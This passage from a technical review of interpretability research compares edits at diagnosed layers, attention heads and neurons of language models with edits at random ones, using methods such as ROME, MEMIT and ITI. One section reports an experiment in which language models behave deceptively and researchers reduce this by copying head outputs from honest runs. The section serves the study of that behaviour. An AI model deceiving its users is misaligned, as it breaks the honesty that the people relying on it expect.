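One test used MEMIT to insert 10,000 true facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, into GPT-J, and the model's accuracy on them rose from 26.4% to 96.7%. This is closer to a repair than most editing tests are, although the edits may have added knowledge that the model never had. The test compared MEMIT with other editing methods, not with MEMIT at other layers, so it can't show that layers 3 to 8 were the right ones to edit.

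### Tracing and editing compared fact by fact

When Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, they edited GPT-2 XL at many combinations of layer and token. The edits carried over best to rewordings when they targeted the subject's last token in the middle layers, with a peak at layer 18. Meng and colleagues took the match with their average traces as confirmation. But averages can match even when the trace peak and the best layer to edit differ for individual facts. One fact's trace might peak at layer 3 and another's at layer 18, while edits to both work best at layer 6.

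To look at individual facts, Hase and colleagues took 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completed correctly, so that there was knowledge to locate. They traced each one, then used ROME to insert a false answer at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, always starting from the original model. They measured success by

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

where P is now the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.98 scores about 0.98.

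Many of the facts had their strongest traces outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but ROME still changed these facts. Its average rewrite score was about 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. Hase and colleagues had tuned ROME's settings at layer 6, which if anything favoured that layer.

At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with strong traces there were slightly harder to overwrite. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also used regression to predict rewrite scores. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, which is 0.1 percentage points more than layer alone.

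In the experiment, tracing an individual fact and moving its edit to the layer where the trace peaks brought no benefit. This does not mean that a random layer is as good as the diagnosed one, because a random choice will sometimes land on a layer where the edit fails. Hase and colleagues advise ignoring the individual trace and always editing an early-to-middle layer, the range that the average traces had already indicated.

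The figure of 94.7% makes the layers look more different than they are, at least on this measure. Eight of the nine averages lie between 96% and 100%, so the last layer must account for nearly all the variance that the choice of layer explains. ROME can hardly work there, whatever the layer stores, because it writes at the subject's last token, and after the last layer no attention head remains to carry the change to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Among the other eight layers, if the scores are treated as success rates, an insertion at layer 6 is at most about 1.03 times as likely to succeed as one at another layer (0.99/0.96), so a success at layer 6 is almost no evidence that the model stored the fact there.

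The trace also added little on rewordings of the prompt, where the choice of layer left most of the variance in ROME's success unexplained. Layer alone explained 27.9% of that variance, and adding the trace raised the figure to just 30.3%. This is evidence against the possibility that the diagnosis didn't matter earlier only because the scores were so close to 100% that they left little for any predictor to explain within a layer.

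Another worry is that the model spreads each fact over so many layers that every edit changes part of it. To test this, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers, and tracing added 0.2 points. The results were also similar in GPT-2 XL, on zsRE, and with a different diagnosis, in which they set MLP outputs to zero and measured how much of the right answer's probability was lost.

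### Tasks closer to tracing or to repair

Causal tracing measures the recovery of a true answer, which is a very different task from inserting a falsehood. Hase and colleagues therefore devised four more editing tasks that resemble tracing more closely. They ran each task with four methods: ROME, MEMIT spread over five layers, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The table shows how much of the variance in rewrite score the choice of layer explained, as a range over the four methods, and the most that tracing added with any of them.

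| Task | Aim of the edit | Explained by layer | Most added by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Produce a false answer | 67.7–94.7% | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Produce the answer the model gave when the subject was corrupted | 6.7–75.1% | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Make the true answer unlikely | 64.3–92.5% | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 38.3–90.5% | 1.1 points |
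| Fact Forcing | Produce the true answer although the subject is corrupted | 34.5–69.7% | 3.2 points |

Fact Amplification is closest to a repair in its prompt and aim. The edit has to raise the probability of "Spain" after the words "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". Tracing added nothing measurable to the prediction of ROME's success, 0.1 points for MEMIT and about one point for fine-tuning. It should have added more if the model recalls this fact at a particular layer, because strengthening that layer should then be a good way to make the answer more likely. This evidence is limited because GPT-J already completed these prompts correctly, so the edits strengthened recall that was working.

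In Fact Forcing, the best case for tracing, the model starts from a damaged state, but the experimenters caused the damage. Adding tracing results raised the explained variance in edit success from 63.4% to 66.6% for fine-tuning of five layers, a small but statistically significant gain, and by only 0.3 points for ROME. Hase and colleagues attribute the gain to the corrupted input, because tasks that shared only the target answer or the direction of the change showed no comparable relation between tracing and edit success. Tracing thus predicted success best when the edit was made under the same artificial conditions as the diagnosis. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing layers by tracing.

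None of the five tasks involves a fact that the model failed to recall by itself. Standard causal tracing can't easily diagnose such a failure, since it needs a clean run in which the right answer is likely. If the answer is unlikely in the clean run, restoring states from that run can recover little of the answer's probability, and the denominator of the tracing effect is close to zero. Li and colleagues avoided this in the Dupin case by taking the states from a simpler question that the model could answer.

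### Why edits work away from the traced layer

Hase and colleagues suggest that edits away from the traced layer override the stored fact. Layers gradually add information to the residual stream, and a strong enough vector from one layer may outweigh the contributions of five or ten others, whether they come before or after it. On this account, many layers could store a fact, but only a few happen to do so.

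This resembles Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle MLP layer could store a given fact equally well. They drew on evidence that transformer layers can be swapped with little effect on behaviour. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage, so they find it surprising that it matters so little which layer is edited, and they leave the question open.

In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) give an example that fits the idea of overriding. They converted the residual stream of GPT-2 XL into candidate next words after each layer. For the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", the first sign of South Africa among the top ten candidates appeared at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" was already the top candidate at layer 24. If the edit had simply replaced the stored birthplace, the new answer should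 have emerged at about the same depth as the old one. Editing at layer 7, the layer causal tracing would have indicated, gave similar results.

The same tool also raises doubts about the individual traces. For the Eiffel Tower's location, tracing pointed to layer 16 with one prompt wording, layer 12 with another and layer 20 with a third. These are only a few hand-picked prompts, but if such shifts are common, a single trace is a noisy measure of where a fact is. That noise would weaken any correlation, so the null result may come partly from unreliable diagnoses rather than from location being irrelevant.

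Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing identifies where representations carry information about a fact, which is a separate question from where an intervention would best change the answer. They therefore do not conclude that tracing is wrong, and they credit it with showing the importance of the subject's last token, where ROME does work better on average than at other tokens. But if the two questions are separate, the success or failure of an edit neither confirms nor refutes a diagnosis based on tracing. Guo and colleagues later argued that a different kind of localization, which searches for the components that look up a fact, does help in choosing where to edit.

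### One layer for every fact

If tracing individual facts does not help, an editor might do nearly as well by using the same layer for all of them. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) tested this on GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B with R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME. It edited each query at every layer, then compared the best layer for each query with the single layer that did best over the whole dataset, called a golden layer.

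Choosing the best layer for each query after seeing the results of the edits gives an upper limit on what any diagnosis of individual facts could achieve. On three of the five datasets (ZSRE, WikiRecent and CounterFact), the golden layer came within 2.4 percentage points of this limit in every model, measured by the share of the new answer's words or word pieces that the model predicted correctly. Even a perfect diagnosis of each fact would therefore have improved the results on these datasets very little.

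WikiBio, a set of biographical statements, is an exception that matters here because Datta and colleagues use it to test the correction of existing knowledge. In GPT-2 XL, the best layer for each query scored 89.0%, the golden layer 82.6%, and the layer chosen by causal tracing 68.9%. In Gemma3-12B, the figures were 93.0%, 85.4% and 68.2%. Diagnosing the right layer for each statement could therefore have improved these edits noticeably, but causal tracing, even averaged over a sample of queries, led to a worse layer than trial and error did.

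The golden layer is not unique either. On CounterFact, edits to Gemma3-12B scored 99.4% at layer 8 and 100% at layer 35. The best layer also depends on the metric. For GPT-2 XL on ZSRE, it was layer 19 for the edited prompt, layer 17 for a rewording and layer 29 for related questions that require a step of reasoning. Layer 47, the last, was best for leaving unrelated facts unchanged, presumably because an edit there does almost nothing.

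Datta and colleagues also edited randomly chosen layers on ZSRE, a comparison that readers sometimes mistakenly attribute to Hase and colleagues. They compared the results with those for two other layers, one selected by causal tracing and the other by their own method, which picks the layer where the gradients for the old and new answers have the largest inner product. Because their method uses the new answer, it is better seen as a guide to where an edit will succeed than as a diagnosis of where the fact is stored.

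| Model | Prompt | Traced layer | Random layers | Gradient-chosen layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Edited prompt | 96.7% | 85.4% | 98.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | Rewording | 74.7% | 59.2% | 81.5% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Edited prompt | 95.9% | 95.8% | 96.3% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Rewording | 88.6% | 81.2% | 89.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | Edited prompt | 85.8% | 82.0% | 95.4% |
| Gemma3-12B | Rewording | 70.4% | 76.9% | 88.0% |

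On rewordings, choosing the layer by tracing had a net effect of 15.5 points in GPT-2 XL, 7.4 in LLaMA2-7B and −6.5 in Gemma3-12B. A layer chosen from many traces therefore did better than a random one in two of the three models, which is compatible with the finding that the trace of a single fact is no guide. This evidence is thin because each random figure is the mean of only three layers. Even if the traced layer had beaten all three, a permutation test could not have given a p-value below 0.25. The gradient-chosen layer scored highest in every row of the table, but in Gemma3-12B it also disturbed unrelated facts more, leaving the model's predictions on them unchanged 77.4% of the time, compared with 94.2% for the traced layer.

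### Newer models

Researchers still choose layers by tracing. *Moir* (2026) edits the seven adjacent layers with the largest total tracing effect (layers 2 to 8 in Llama-3.1-8B). *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the original traces on Gemma-2-2B and edits layers 3 to 10 with MEMIT, but it also compares eight candidate bands of layers on the same 1,000 CounterFact facts.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, extended the comparison to models that fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. They used MEMIT to insert 500 CounterFact facts at a time and varied which layers they edited. Edits succeeded across a broad range of layers and worked best in the early-to-middle ones, which overlapped with the traced region but did not match it exactly. They therefore chose their layers by directly measuring how well the edits worked.

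Park and Jo's results also show that a weaker trace does not necessarily make edits less successful. In LLaMA-3-8B, restoring the best state recovered 73% to 86% of the lost probability, depending on how confident the model had been. In LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model of similar size, it recovered only 18% to 31%. Yet edits worked about equally well in both kinds of model when the new answer was a single token. Longer answers were much harder to insert in the diffusion models, for a reason unrelated to location. The edit had been optimised only for a fully masked answer, whereas the model fills in a long answer piece by piece. Including partly filled answers in the optimisation recovered most of the lost performance.

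These three newer studies average their traces over many facts, so none repeats the fact-by-fact test of Hase and colleagues. That test covers two older models, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, and short English prompts about simple relations between a subject and an object.

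## Comparing diagnosed attention heads with random heads

LLaMA-7B has only 32 layers but 1,024 attention heads, so researchers can compare a diagnosed set of heads with many random sets of the same size. Wang and Veitch did this while steering a model towards truthful answers. They found that the diagnosed heads clearly outperformed random ones when they computed the steering vectors by a simple recipe, but that random heads often did just as well when they trained the best intervention they could find for each set. Which comparison to trust depends on how much an intervention can add to a model by itself. Several other experiments with attention heads are relevant to this question, though none of them repairs a failed recall of a particular fact.

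### How inference-time intervention works

The simple recipe is inference-time intervention (ITI). Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, designed it for models that seem to hold the right answer but give a wrong one. In LLaMA-7B, the accuracy with which probes told true answers from false ones was 40 percentage points higher than the model's own accuracy on TruthfulQA. ITI tries to close that gap in four steps:

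1. Train a probe on every head. The researchers feed the model a question followed by a true or false answer and record each head's output at the last token, a vector of 128 numbers. A logistic regression then learns to predict from this vector whether the answer is true. For many heads the probe does no better than guessing, while the best reaches 83.3% on held-out examples.
2. Choose the K heads with the most accurate probes.
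3. Compute a steering vector for each chosen head. Its direction θ runs from the head's average output on false answers to its average output on true ones. Its length is σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along that direction.
4. Add α times this vector to the head's output at every token the model generates, where α is a strength that the researcher chooses.

Leaving out the MLP, a layer then updates the residual stream x as follows:

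x_new = x + Σ_h Q_h (o_h + α σ_h θ_h)

Here o_h is the output of head h, Q_h is the matrix that maps it into the residual stream, and θ_h is zero for every head outside the chosen set. The added term doesn't depend on the prompt, so ITI amounts to adding one constant vector per layer.

Li, Patel and colleagues tried several values and chose 48 heads and a strength of 15 for LLaMA-7B. They scored answers by multiplying the truthful share by the informative share, because a model that always replied "I have no comment" would score perfectly on truthfulness alone. In one comparison, ITI raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5% to 42.3%, but a prompt with example answers did better than ITI when both used the same small share of the data.

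Two of the controls come close to testing the diagnosis. Steering the chosen heads in random directions, at the strength that worked best for those directions, scored 31.2%, so the choice of direction mattered. Steering all the heads scored 35.4%, so steering only some of them was better. Neither result shows whether 48 random heads would have done as well as the 48 with the best probes.

### The same recipe at random heads

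Wang and Veitch compared diagnosed heads with random heads in Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions. They steered 16 of its 1,024 heads and used 60% of the TruthfulQA questions for training. Two language models fine-tuned as judges rated the answers for truthfulness and informativeness.

The diagnosed heads scored much higher than the random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. This appears to support the diagnosis strongly, because each of the 16 random sets had the same number and kind of heads as the diagnosed set, and its steering vectors and strength were chosen separately.

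Random heads are a problematic comparison for ITI because it chooses heads using the same activations that supply its steering vectors, so the vector at a head with a poor probe is mostly noise. ITI still applies that vector at full length, because it scales by the head's overall variation and not by the size of the difference between true and false activations. A typical random head is therefore shifted by an ordinary amount in a nearly arbitrary direction, and Li, Patel and colleagues had already found that such shifts do almost nothing even at the best heads.

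So the first comparison may have tested good vectors against bad ones. It still shows that probe accuracy is a sensible way to choose heads for ITI.

### The best intervention at each location

Wang and Veitch then trained the intervention separately for each set of heads. They paired truthful with untruthful answers to the same question, 6,560 pairs in all, and used a training objective called IPO (identity preference optimisation). For a truthful answer y⁺ and an untruthful answer y⁻, the loss is

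[ log( (π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) / (π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ) − 1/(2τ) ]²

where π is the edited model's probability for an answer and π₀ the original model's. The loss is zero when the edit has multiplied the odds in favour of the truthful answer by e^(1/(2τ)). Wang and Veitch tried values of τ from 0.1 to 0.5, so the target was a factor between about 2.7 and 148. Overshooting the target also raises the loss, which discourages the edit from changing the model more than it needs to.

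They first trained a rank-one LoRA update to the attention output matrices of every layer. This gave a nearly perfect combination of truthfulness and informativeness, far better than ITI's, and they used the result as their estimate of the best that any intervention could achieve. They describe the update as fine-tuning the entire model, although it leaves the MLPs and most of the attention weights unchanged.

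To confine the edit to chosen heads, they rewrote the update so that each layer computes

x_new = x + Σ_h Q_h o_h + (a · o) Σ_h Q_h b_h

The trained vector b_h replaces ITI's steering vector and is zero for heads outside the chosen set. The dot product a · o replaces the fixed strength, where a is a second trained vector and o is the combined outputs of all the heads in the layer, so the strength varies with the text.

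With this intervention, the 16 diagnosed heads did about as well as the unrestricted update. The random heads often did too, although the same heads had done badly with ITI's vectors. Wang and Veitch support the match with plotted scores, not an equivalence test, so the diagnosed heads could still have a small advantage, but one much smaller than the earlier gap.

Intervening on sixteen heads might be enough to produce any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch trained interventions at 24 single heads chosen at random. The interventions at five of these heads matched the unrestricted update, and none of the five heads had a high probe accuracy.

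Five of the 24 sampled heads (21%) were each sufficient alone, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 42%. If the sample is representative, the same is true of somewhere between 70 and 430 of the model's heads, so truthfulness can be controlled from more than one head or one small group. But the other 19 heads fell short, so location still mattered.

The finding about probe accuracy shows that a head can work without an accurate probe. It doesn't show whether heads with accurate probes work more often, because a random sample of 24 heads contains on average only 0.4 of the 16 heads with the best probes, and few of the five would be expected to be among them. Testing this would require a sample of heads with accurate probes.

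The diagnosed heads still did slightly better than random heads on multiple-choice scores, which compare the probabilities of fixed answers. Wang and Veitch suggest that the diagnosed heads might have a special effect on what the model "knows" but not on what it writes, since a model can give a true answer a higher probability than a false one and still produce neither. They add that this is not rigorous evidence for localization.

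There are two more mundane explanations. The probes were trained on fixed answers like those in the multiple-choice test, so that test is closer to the diagnosis than free writing is. Also, if nearly every set of heads reaches the best possible score on written answers, that score can't show a difference between them.

### Whether a trained edit can work anywhere

The second comparison removes a bias against random heads, but it may introduce one in their favour. If training can install truthful behaviour almost anywhere, a tie between diagnosed and random heads is weak evidence about how the model handled truthfulness before the edit.

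Wang and Veitch's edit has many trainable parameters with which to do this. At a single head, ITI estimates 128 numbers from averages. The trained edit optimises 128 numbers in b and another 4,096 in a, because a takes the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer as input. "Single head" therefore describes only where the edit writes. An edit at a random head could set its strength using a signal from another head in the layer, perhaps one with an excellent probe.

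The sets also didn't all have the same number of trainable parameters, because each layer that contains a chosen head gets its own *a*. Sixteen heads spread over 16 layers have about 67,600 trainable parameters, while 16 heads in four layers have about 18,400. Random sets tend to be spread over more layers, so if the diagnosed heads were more concentrated, the random sets had extra capacity.

Other research suggests how an edit could succeed in a place the model doesn't normally use. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) studied experiments that replace an activation along only one direction. They found that this can change the answer through a dormant pathway, a route from the edited component to the output that is inactive in ordinary use. They also showed that these replacements are roughly equivalent to rank-one edits of a weight matrix,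 and offered this as an explanation of why ROME works in layers where causal tracing finds no trace of the fact. Their argument concerns MLPs, but Wang and Veitch's edits to attention heads are also rank-one, so something similar may have happened there. Nobody has shown that it did.

Wang and Veitch's main claim is that a successful edit at the diagnosed heads does not support the diagnosis. This holds even if training can write the behaviour in anywhere, because success is then about as probable under a false diagnosis as under a true one, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. They also suggest that truthfulness does not appear to be localizable at all. That claim is much stronger, and the comparison with random heads does not establish it, because random heads could respond to training in the same way even if the unedited model relied entirely on the 16 heads with the best probes.

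An intervention can be too weak or too strong for comparing diagnosed heads with random ones. With ITI's vectors, most random heads fail because their vectors are poor. With a flexible trained edit, many heads succeed regardless of what they did before the edit. A more informative experiment would fit the intervention to each location but limit its ability to add something new.

### Trained vectors with less freedom

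Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, used roughly this kind of intervention. They trained one constant vector for each chosen head, and its strength did not vary with the text. In Llama 2-7B they did this at 32 heads, training 4,096 numbers in total, slightly fewer than Wang and Veitch trained at a single head.

In a short preliminary round of training, LoFiT learns factors that rescale each head's output, with a penalty that keeps most factors small, and then selects the heads with the largest factors. Yin and colleagues also trained vectors at heads selected with ITI's probes and at heads drawn uniformly at random. Other ways of drawing random heads, such as taking the same number from each layer, did worse.

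The table shows accuracy on TruthfulQA and two reasoning tasks, MQuAKE and CLUTRR. In MQuAKE, the model answers a two-step question as if some fact were different. In CLUTRR, it works out how two characters in a story are related. The last column is the gain at random heads as a share of the gain at LoFiT's heads.

| Task | Model | Unedited | Random heads | Probe-chosen heads | LoFiT's heads | Share of gain at random heads |
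|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Gemma-7B | 31.5% | 55.2% | 56.7% | 60.5% | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 2-7B | 28.4% | 46.6% | 57.1% | 58.1% | 61% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 2-13B | 29.1% | 54.3% | 56.5% | 56.7% | 91% |
| MQuAKE | Gemma-7B | 23.3% | 65.2% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 91% |
| MQuAKE | Llama 2-7B | 18.9% | 71.9% | 73.8% | 73.4% | 97% |
| MQuAKE | Llama 2-13B | 25.4% | 67.1% | 74.6% | 76.2% | 82% |
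| CLUTRR | Gemma-7B | 60.2% | 86.0% | 84.8% | 86.7% | 97% |
| CLUTRR | Llama 2-7B | 64.7% | 88.0% | 86.7% | 89.7% | 93% |
| CLUTRR | Llama 2-13B | 64.7% | 90.7% | 87.6% | 89.7% | 104% |

Most of the improvement came from training vectors on attention heads, regardless of which heads were chosen. On TruthfulQA, LoFiT's heads outscored random heads by 5.3, 11.5 and 2.4 points in the three models, out of total gains of nearly 30 points. LoFiT's heads did better than random ones in eight of the nine comparisons, so the choice of heads probably mattered a little.

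In all three models, the heads chosen by ITI's probes outperformed random heads on TruthfulQA and MQuAKE but did worse on CLUTRR. The TruthfulQA figures are multiple-choice scores, so they agree with the advantage that Wang and Veitch found on that measure.

LoFiT selects the heads at which training for a task has the largest effect, then trains at those heads for the same task. Its advantage over random heads shows that the preliminary round found good places to train, but it is not evidence about where the unedited model goes wrong.

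Yin and colleagues also ran a control that few others have tried, in which they trained vectors for one task at the heads selected for another. This lowered TruthfulQA scores by up to 10 points, and in Llama 2-13B the result could be worse than with random heads, making heads selected for another task an easier baseline to beat. They also trained Llama 2-13B at heads from the layers with the most accurate probes. Its TruthfulQA score rose only from 29.1% to 31.5%, whereas training at random heads raised it to 54.3%. Even a trained vector therefore can't always produce the desired answers if its location is badly chosen.

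In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the heads they selected with those selected by ITI and LoFiT, not with random heads. For each head, they trained a small network to compress the head's outputs into a short sequence of codes, then ranked the heads by how well the codes separated truthful from untruthful answers. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, their top 48 heads barely overlapped with the 48 selected using ITI's probes.

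That model also produced REAL's largest reported gain, a relative improvement of 81.5% over ITI on multiple-choice questions. Much of this gain is due to ITI's poor performance, since ITI lowered the model's score from 40.2% without steering to 24.5%. REAL scored 44.4%, 4.2 points above the unsteered model.

Switching to REAL's heads raised scores more when the vectors were mean differences than when they were trained. In Llama 2-7B, using REAL's heads instead of ITI's raised the score from 32.9% to 39.3% with mean-difference vectors, while using them instead of LoFiT's raised it from 58.1% to 59.6% with trained vectors. In the two other models with both results, the gains were 6.9 and 4.2 points for mean-difference vectors and 1.4 and 1.3 points for trained ones.

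One would expect this if training makes up for a poor location. The comparison is confounded because LoFiT's heads may already have been better than ITI's, and because REAL also adjusts the steering strength for each head. REAL's closest equivalent to a random control compares the five highest-ranked layers with the five lowest-ranked on other behaviours, a much easier test to pass.

### A trained adapter that failed at random heads

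Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) found in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* that training at random heads changed nothing, the opposite of Wang and Veitch's result. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that describes images and often mentions objects that aren't there. This error comes from misperceiving the image or guessing from context, and has little to do with recalling facts.

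The researchers looked for heads that attend less to the image when the model names objects that aren't in it. They silenced these candidates one at a time and kept the 32 heads, spread over 19 layers, whose removal most changed the probability of the hallucinated words. They then trained a LoRA adapter (a small add-on to the model) at these heads to favor human captions over the model's own hallucinated ones.

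The control was another adapter, trained in the same way at 32 random heads. This random set had the same number of heads in each layer as the diagnosed set but shared none with it. On 200 test images, 40% of the captions from the random-head adapter mentioned at least one absent object (a CHAIRs score of 0.400), about the same as for the unmodified model. With the diagnosed heads, the figure was 10% (0.100).

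The adapters may have been less able than Wang and Veitch's edit to add a new behaviour, because they changed what each chosen head attends to and what it reads there, but not the matrix through which it writes to the residual stream. If so, their failure at random heads is good evidence that the location mattered, though there are four reasons for caution.

The first is caption length. Human captions are shorter than LLaVA's, so the training also rewarded brevity, and a shorter caption has fewer chances to mention something that isn't in the image. In the main test, on 400 images, the diagnosed-head adapter cut the average caption from 61.1 words to 27.6. The diagnosed heads may just be a good place to train a model to write less. If the random-head adapter shortened captions just as much and still didn't reduce hallucination, that would be strong evidence against this explanation.

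Sandhu and colleagues tried to control for length by limiting every method to the same number of tokens. The adapter reduced CHAIRs by 21% with a limit of 64 tokens and by 57% with a limit of 128. They take this persistent, growing gap as evidence that shorter captions don't explain the whole effect. But the captions still differed in length under each limit, and the difference grew from 21 words to 39, so the gap in CHAIRs would also be expected to grow if length were the cause. They acknowledge that a fully length-matched comparison is still missing.

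Second, the size of the effect is uncertain. The diagnosed-head adapter scored 0.100 on the 200 control images but 0.265 on the 400 images of the main test, where the untouched model scored 0.370. Chance would hardly ever produce such a large difference between two samples of images, so something else probably differed between the tests. The adapter's advantage looks much smaller in the main test than in the control experiment.

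Third, both adapters used the same training settings, which may have suited one set of heads better than the other. Wang and Veitch needed a learning rate five times higher for 16 heads than for all heads, and 20 times higher for a single head. An adapter that changes nothing may be in the wrong place, or it may not have trained properly. Comparing how well the two adapters learned to prefer the human captions would help show which happened.

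Finally, the control was a single random set of 32 heads. With 200 images, the gap between these two adapters is unlikely to be due to the choice of images, but the result doesn't show how another random set would have done.

### Masking heads and copying their outputs

Kadir and Sonntag (2026) show in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* how misleading a single random set can be. They studied heads that attend to the part of an image a question is about, again in a task that doesn't involve factual recall. They used 12 slightly different methods to diagnose 12 sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, then compared each set with at least 20 random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer as the diagnosed set.

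Every set of heads went through two tests. One steered the heads by forcing their attention onto one of four pictures. The score was the probability of the right answer when the heads attended to the right picture, minus its probability when they attended to a wrong one. Single random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84, so a comparison with only one random set could have supported almost any conclusion. None of the 12 diagnosed sets scored significantly higher than its random sets.

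The other test masked the heads, which stops them from attending to the image. Masking one diagnosed set lowered the probability of the right answer by about 0.126, while the average effect of masking 250 random sets was close to zero, and none of them came near the diagnosed set's effect. In the steering test, however, the same diagnosed set scored 0.148, close to the random average of 0.147.

The steering had no trained parameters, so an intervention can work as well at random heads as at diagnosed ones without being trained. It may only need to be strong. Kadir and Sonntag used a setting that completely overrides a head's own attention, and their pilot experiments suggest that several diagnosed sets stand out from random ones at lower strengths. Masking has the advantage that it can't supply an answer. It could still lower the probability by causing general damage, but when they masked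 sets of heads assembled to cause such damage, the probability fell by at most 0.025.

Copying activations from one run into another can turn a wrong answer into a right one, whereas masking can only show that a model needs certain heads. Copying also gives the researcher less freedom than training does, because the activations come from the model itself. *The Point of No Return* reports an experiment on deception that used this method, copying the outputs of selected heads from honest runs into deceptive ones.

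| Model | Selected heads | Random heads | Random heads in the same layers | Selected heads, shuffled source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 57.6% | 10.4% | 12.4% | 32.5% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 53.2% | 13.6% | 9.1% | 34.3% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 45.5% | 2.5% | 3.8% | 34.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.4% | 27.9% | 25.2% | 67.1% |

The figures in *The Point of No Return* (2026) are average reductions in deception. The selected heads reduced deception by 39.6 to 47.5 percentage points more than random heads did, and it made little difference whether the random heads came from the same layers. The last column shows that when the researchers shuffled the runs they copied from, the selected heads kept more than half of their effect, and nearly all of it in GPT-OSS-20B, so much of what the copied outputs carried was not specific to the case at hand.

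*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) comes closer to repairing factual errors. It studies multiple-choice questions on which a persuasive message had moved a model from the right answer to a wrong one. The researchers copied the output of one head at a time from a run without the message into a run with it, and ranked all the heads in the model by how much of the right answer's lost probability this restored. Because the ranking covers every head, it includes the result for any head that a random draw could have picked.

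In Llama, Gemma and OLMo, the head the researchers had already identified using other messages ranked first, restoring 67%, 73% and 57% of the lost probability respectively. In Qwen, two previously identified heads ranked first and second, restoring about 35% each. No other head in each model did as well under the same intervention, so these heads are unusual in a way that Wang and Veitch's 16 heads were not.

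The copied output could still have carried the right answer, as in the Dupin repair. To test this, the researchers restored only how the head divides its attention among the answer choices and left unchanged the information it reads from each. This also recovered a substantial part of the lost probability, which supports their more specific claim that persuasion works by redirecting the head's attention. Hu and colleagues recommend experiments like this, which distinguish between competing accounts of what a component does, because an effect on the answer shows only that the component matters.

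## Comparing diagnosed neurons with random neurons

Even a fairly small model like Gemma 3 4B has 348,160 neurons, so a diagnosis that names neurons can be far more specific than one that names heads or layers. Small sets of diagnosed neurons have been much better at detecting wrong answers than random sets of the same size, but far less useful for correcting them. Silencing the diagnosed neurons usually changed few answers. In the one study that reported clear gains, they outperformed random neurons mostly because silencing the random neurons did harm.

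### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the neurons with which BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words, expresses a fact. They gave each neuron the score

score = a ∫₀¹ P′(ta) dt = P(a) − P(0)

where a is the neuron's normal activation and P(z) is the probability of the right answer when its activation is z. The score is therefore the probability that the right answer would lose if this neuron alone fell silent. Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly on most wordings of a fact, about four per fact out of 36,864.

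Silencing these neurons lowered the right answer's probability by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When Dai and colleagues did the same to a similar number of neurons chosen for high activation, the probability changed by less than 2%, so high activity alone doesn't give a neuron this much influence. But the drop from silencing was close to guaranteed, because the score already measured the effect of silencing each neuron. The rise from doubling is better evidence, and doubling is also the closest this experiment comes to a repair.

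Dai and colleagues used random neurons as the control in a different test, which injected errors into 340 facts that BERT knew. They subtracted the vector for the old answer from each knowledge neuron's output vector and added eight times the vector for a false answer. The false answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases. The same edit to the same number of random neurons never succeeded.

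This result may be less decisive than it looks, because a random neuron is probably almost inactive on any given prompt. Editing its output vector would then barely change the residual stream, whatever the neuron's role. The highly active neurons from the first experiment would have been a fairer control, but Dai and colleagues compared the edits only with random neurons.

A higher probability for the right answer also doesn't mean the model will give it. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 10% and a wrong one has 40%. A 31% rise takes the right answer to about 13%, and the model still answers wrongly.

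In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the same method to find neurons for grammatical agreement, as in "those horses" rather than "that horses". A single neuron in BERT stood out for plural words, and silencing it lowered the probability of "these", "those" and other plural words. But silencing such neurons overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence.

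Editing facts was also unreliable. Niu and colleagues cite tests in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer in 47.9% of cases for one combination of model and dataset but only 1.7% for another. They conclude that these neurons hold a lot of information but that the rest of the model determines the final output. They also doubt that this information amounts to knowledge, because silencing the plural neuron also reduced the probability of "scattered", which merely tends to appear with plural nouns.

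### How researchers select H-Neurons

Gao and colleagues looked for "H-Neurons" (for "hallucination"), neurons associated with errors. They had a model answer each question in TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that it answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time. They then used GPT-4o to mark the words that stated the answer, to separate them from filler such as "The answer is".

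They next measured how much each neuron contributes to the output of its MLP:

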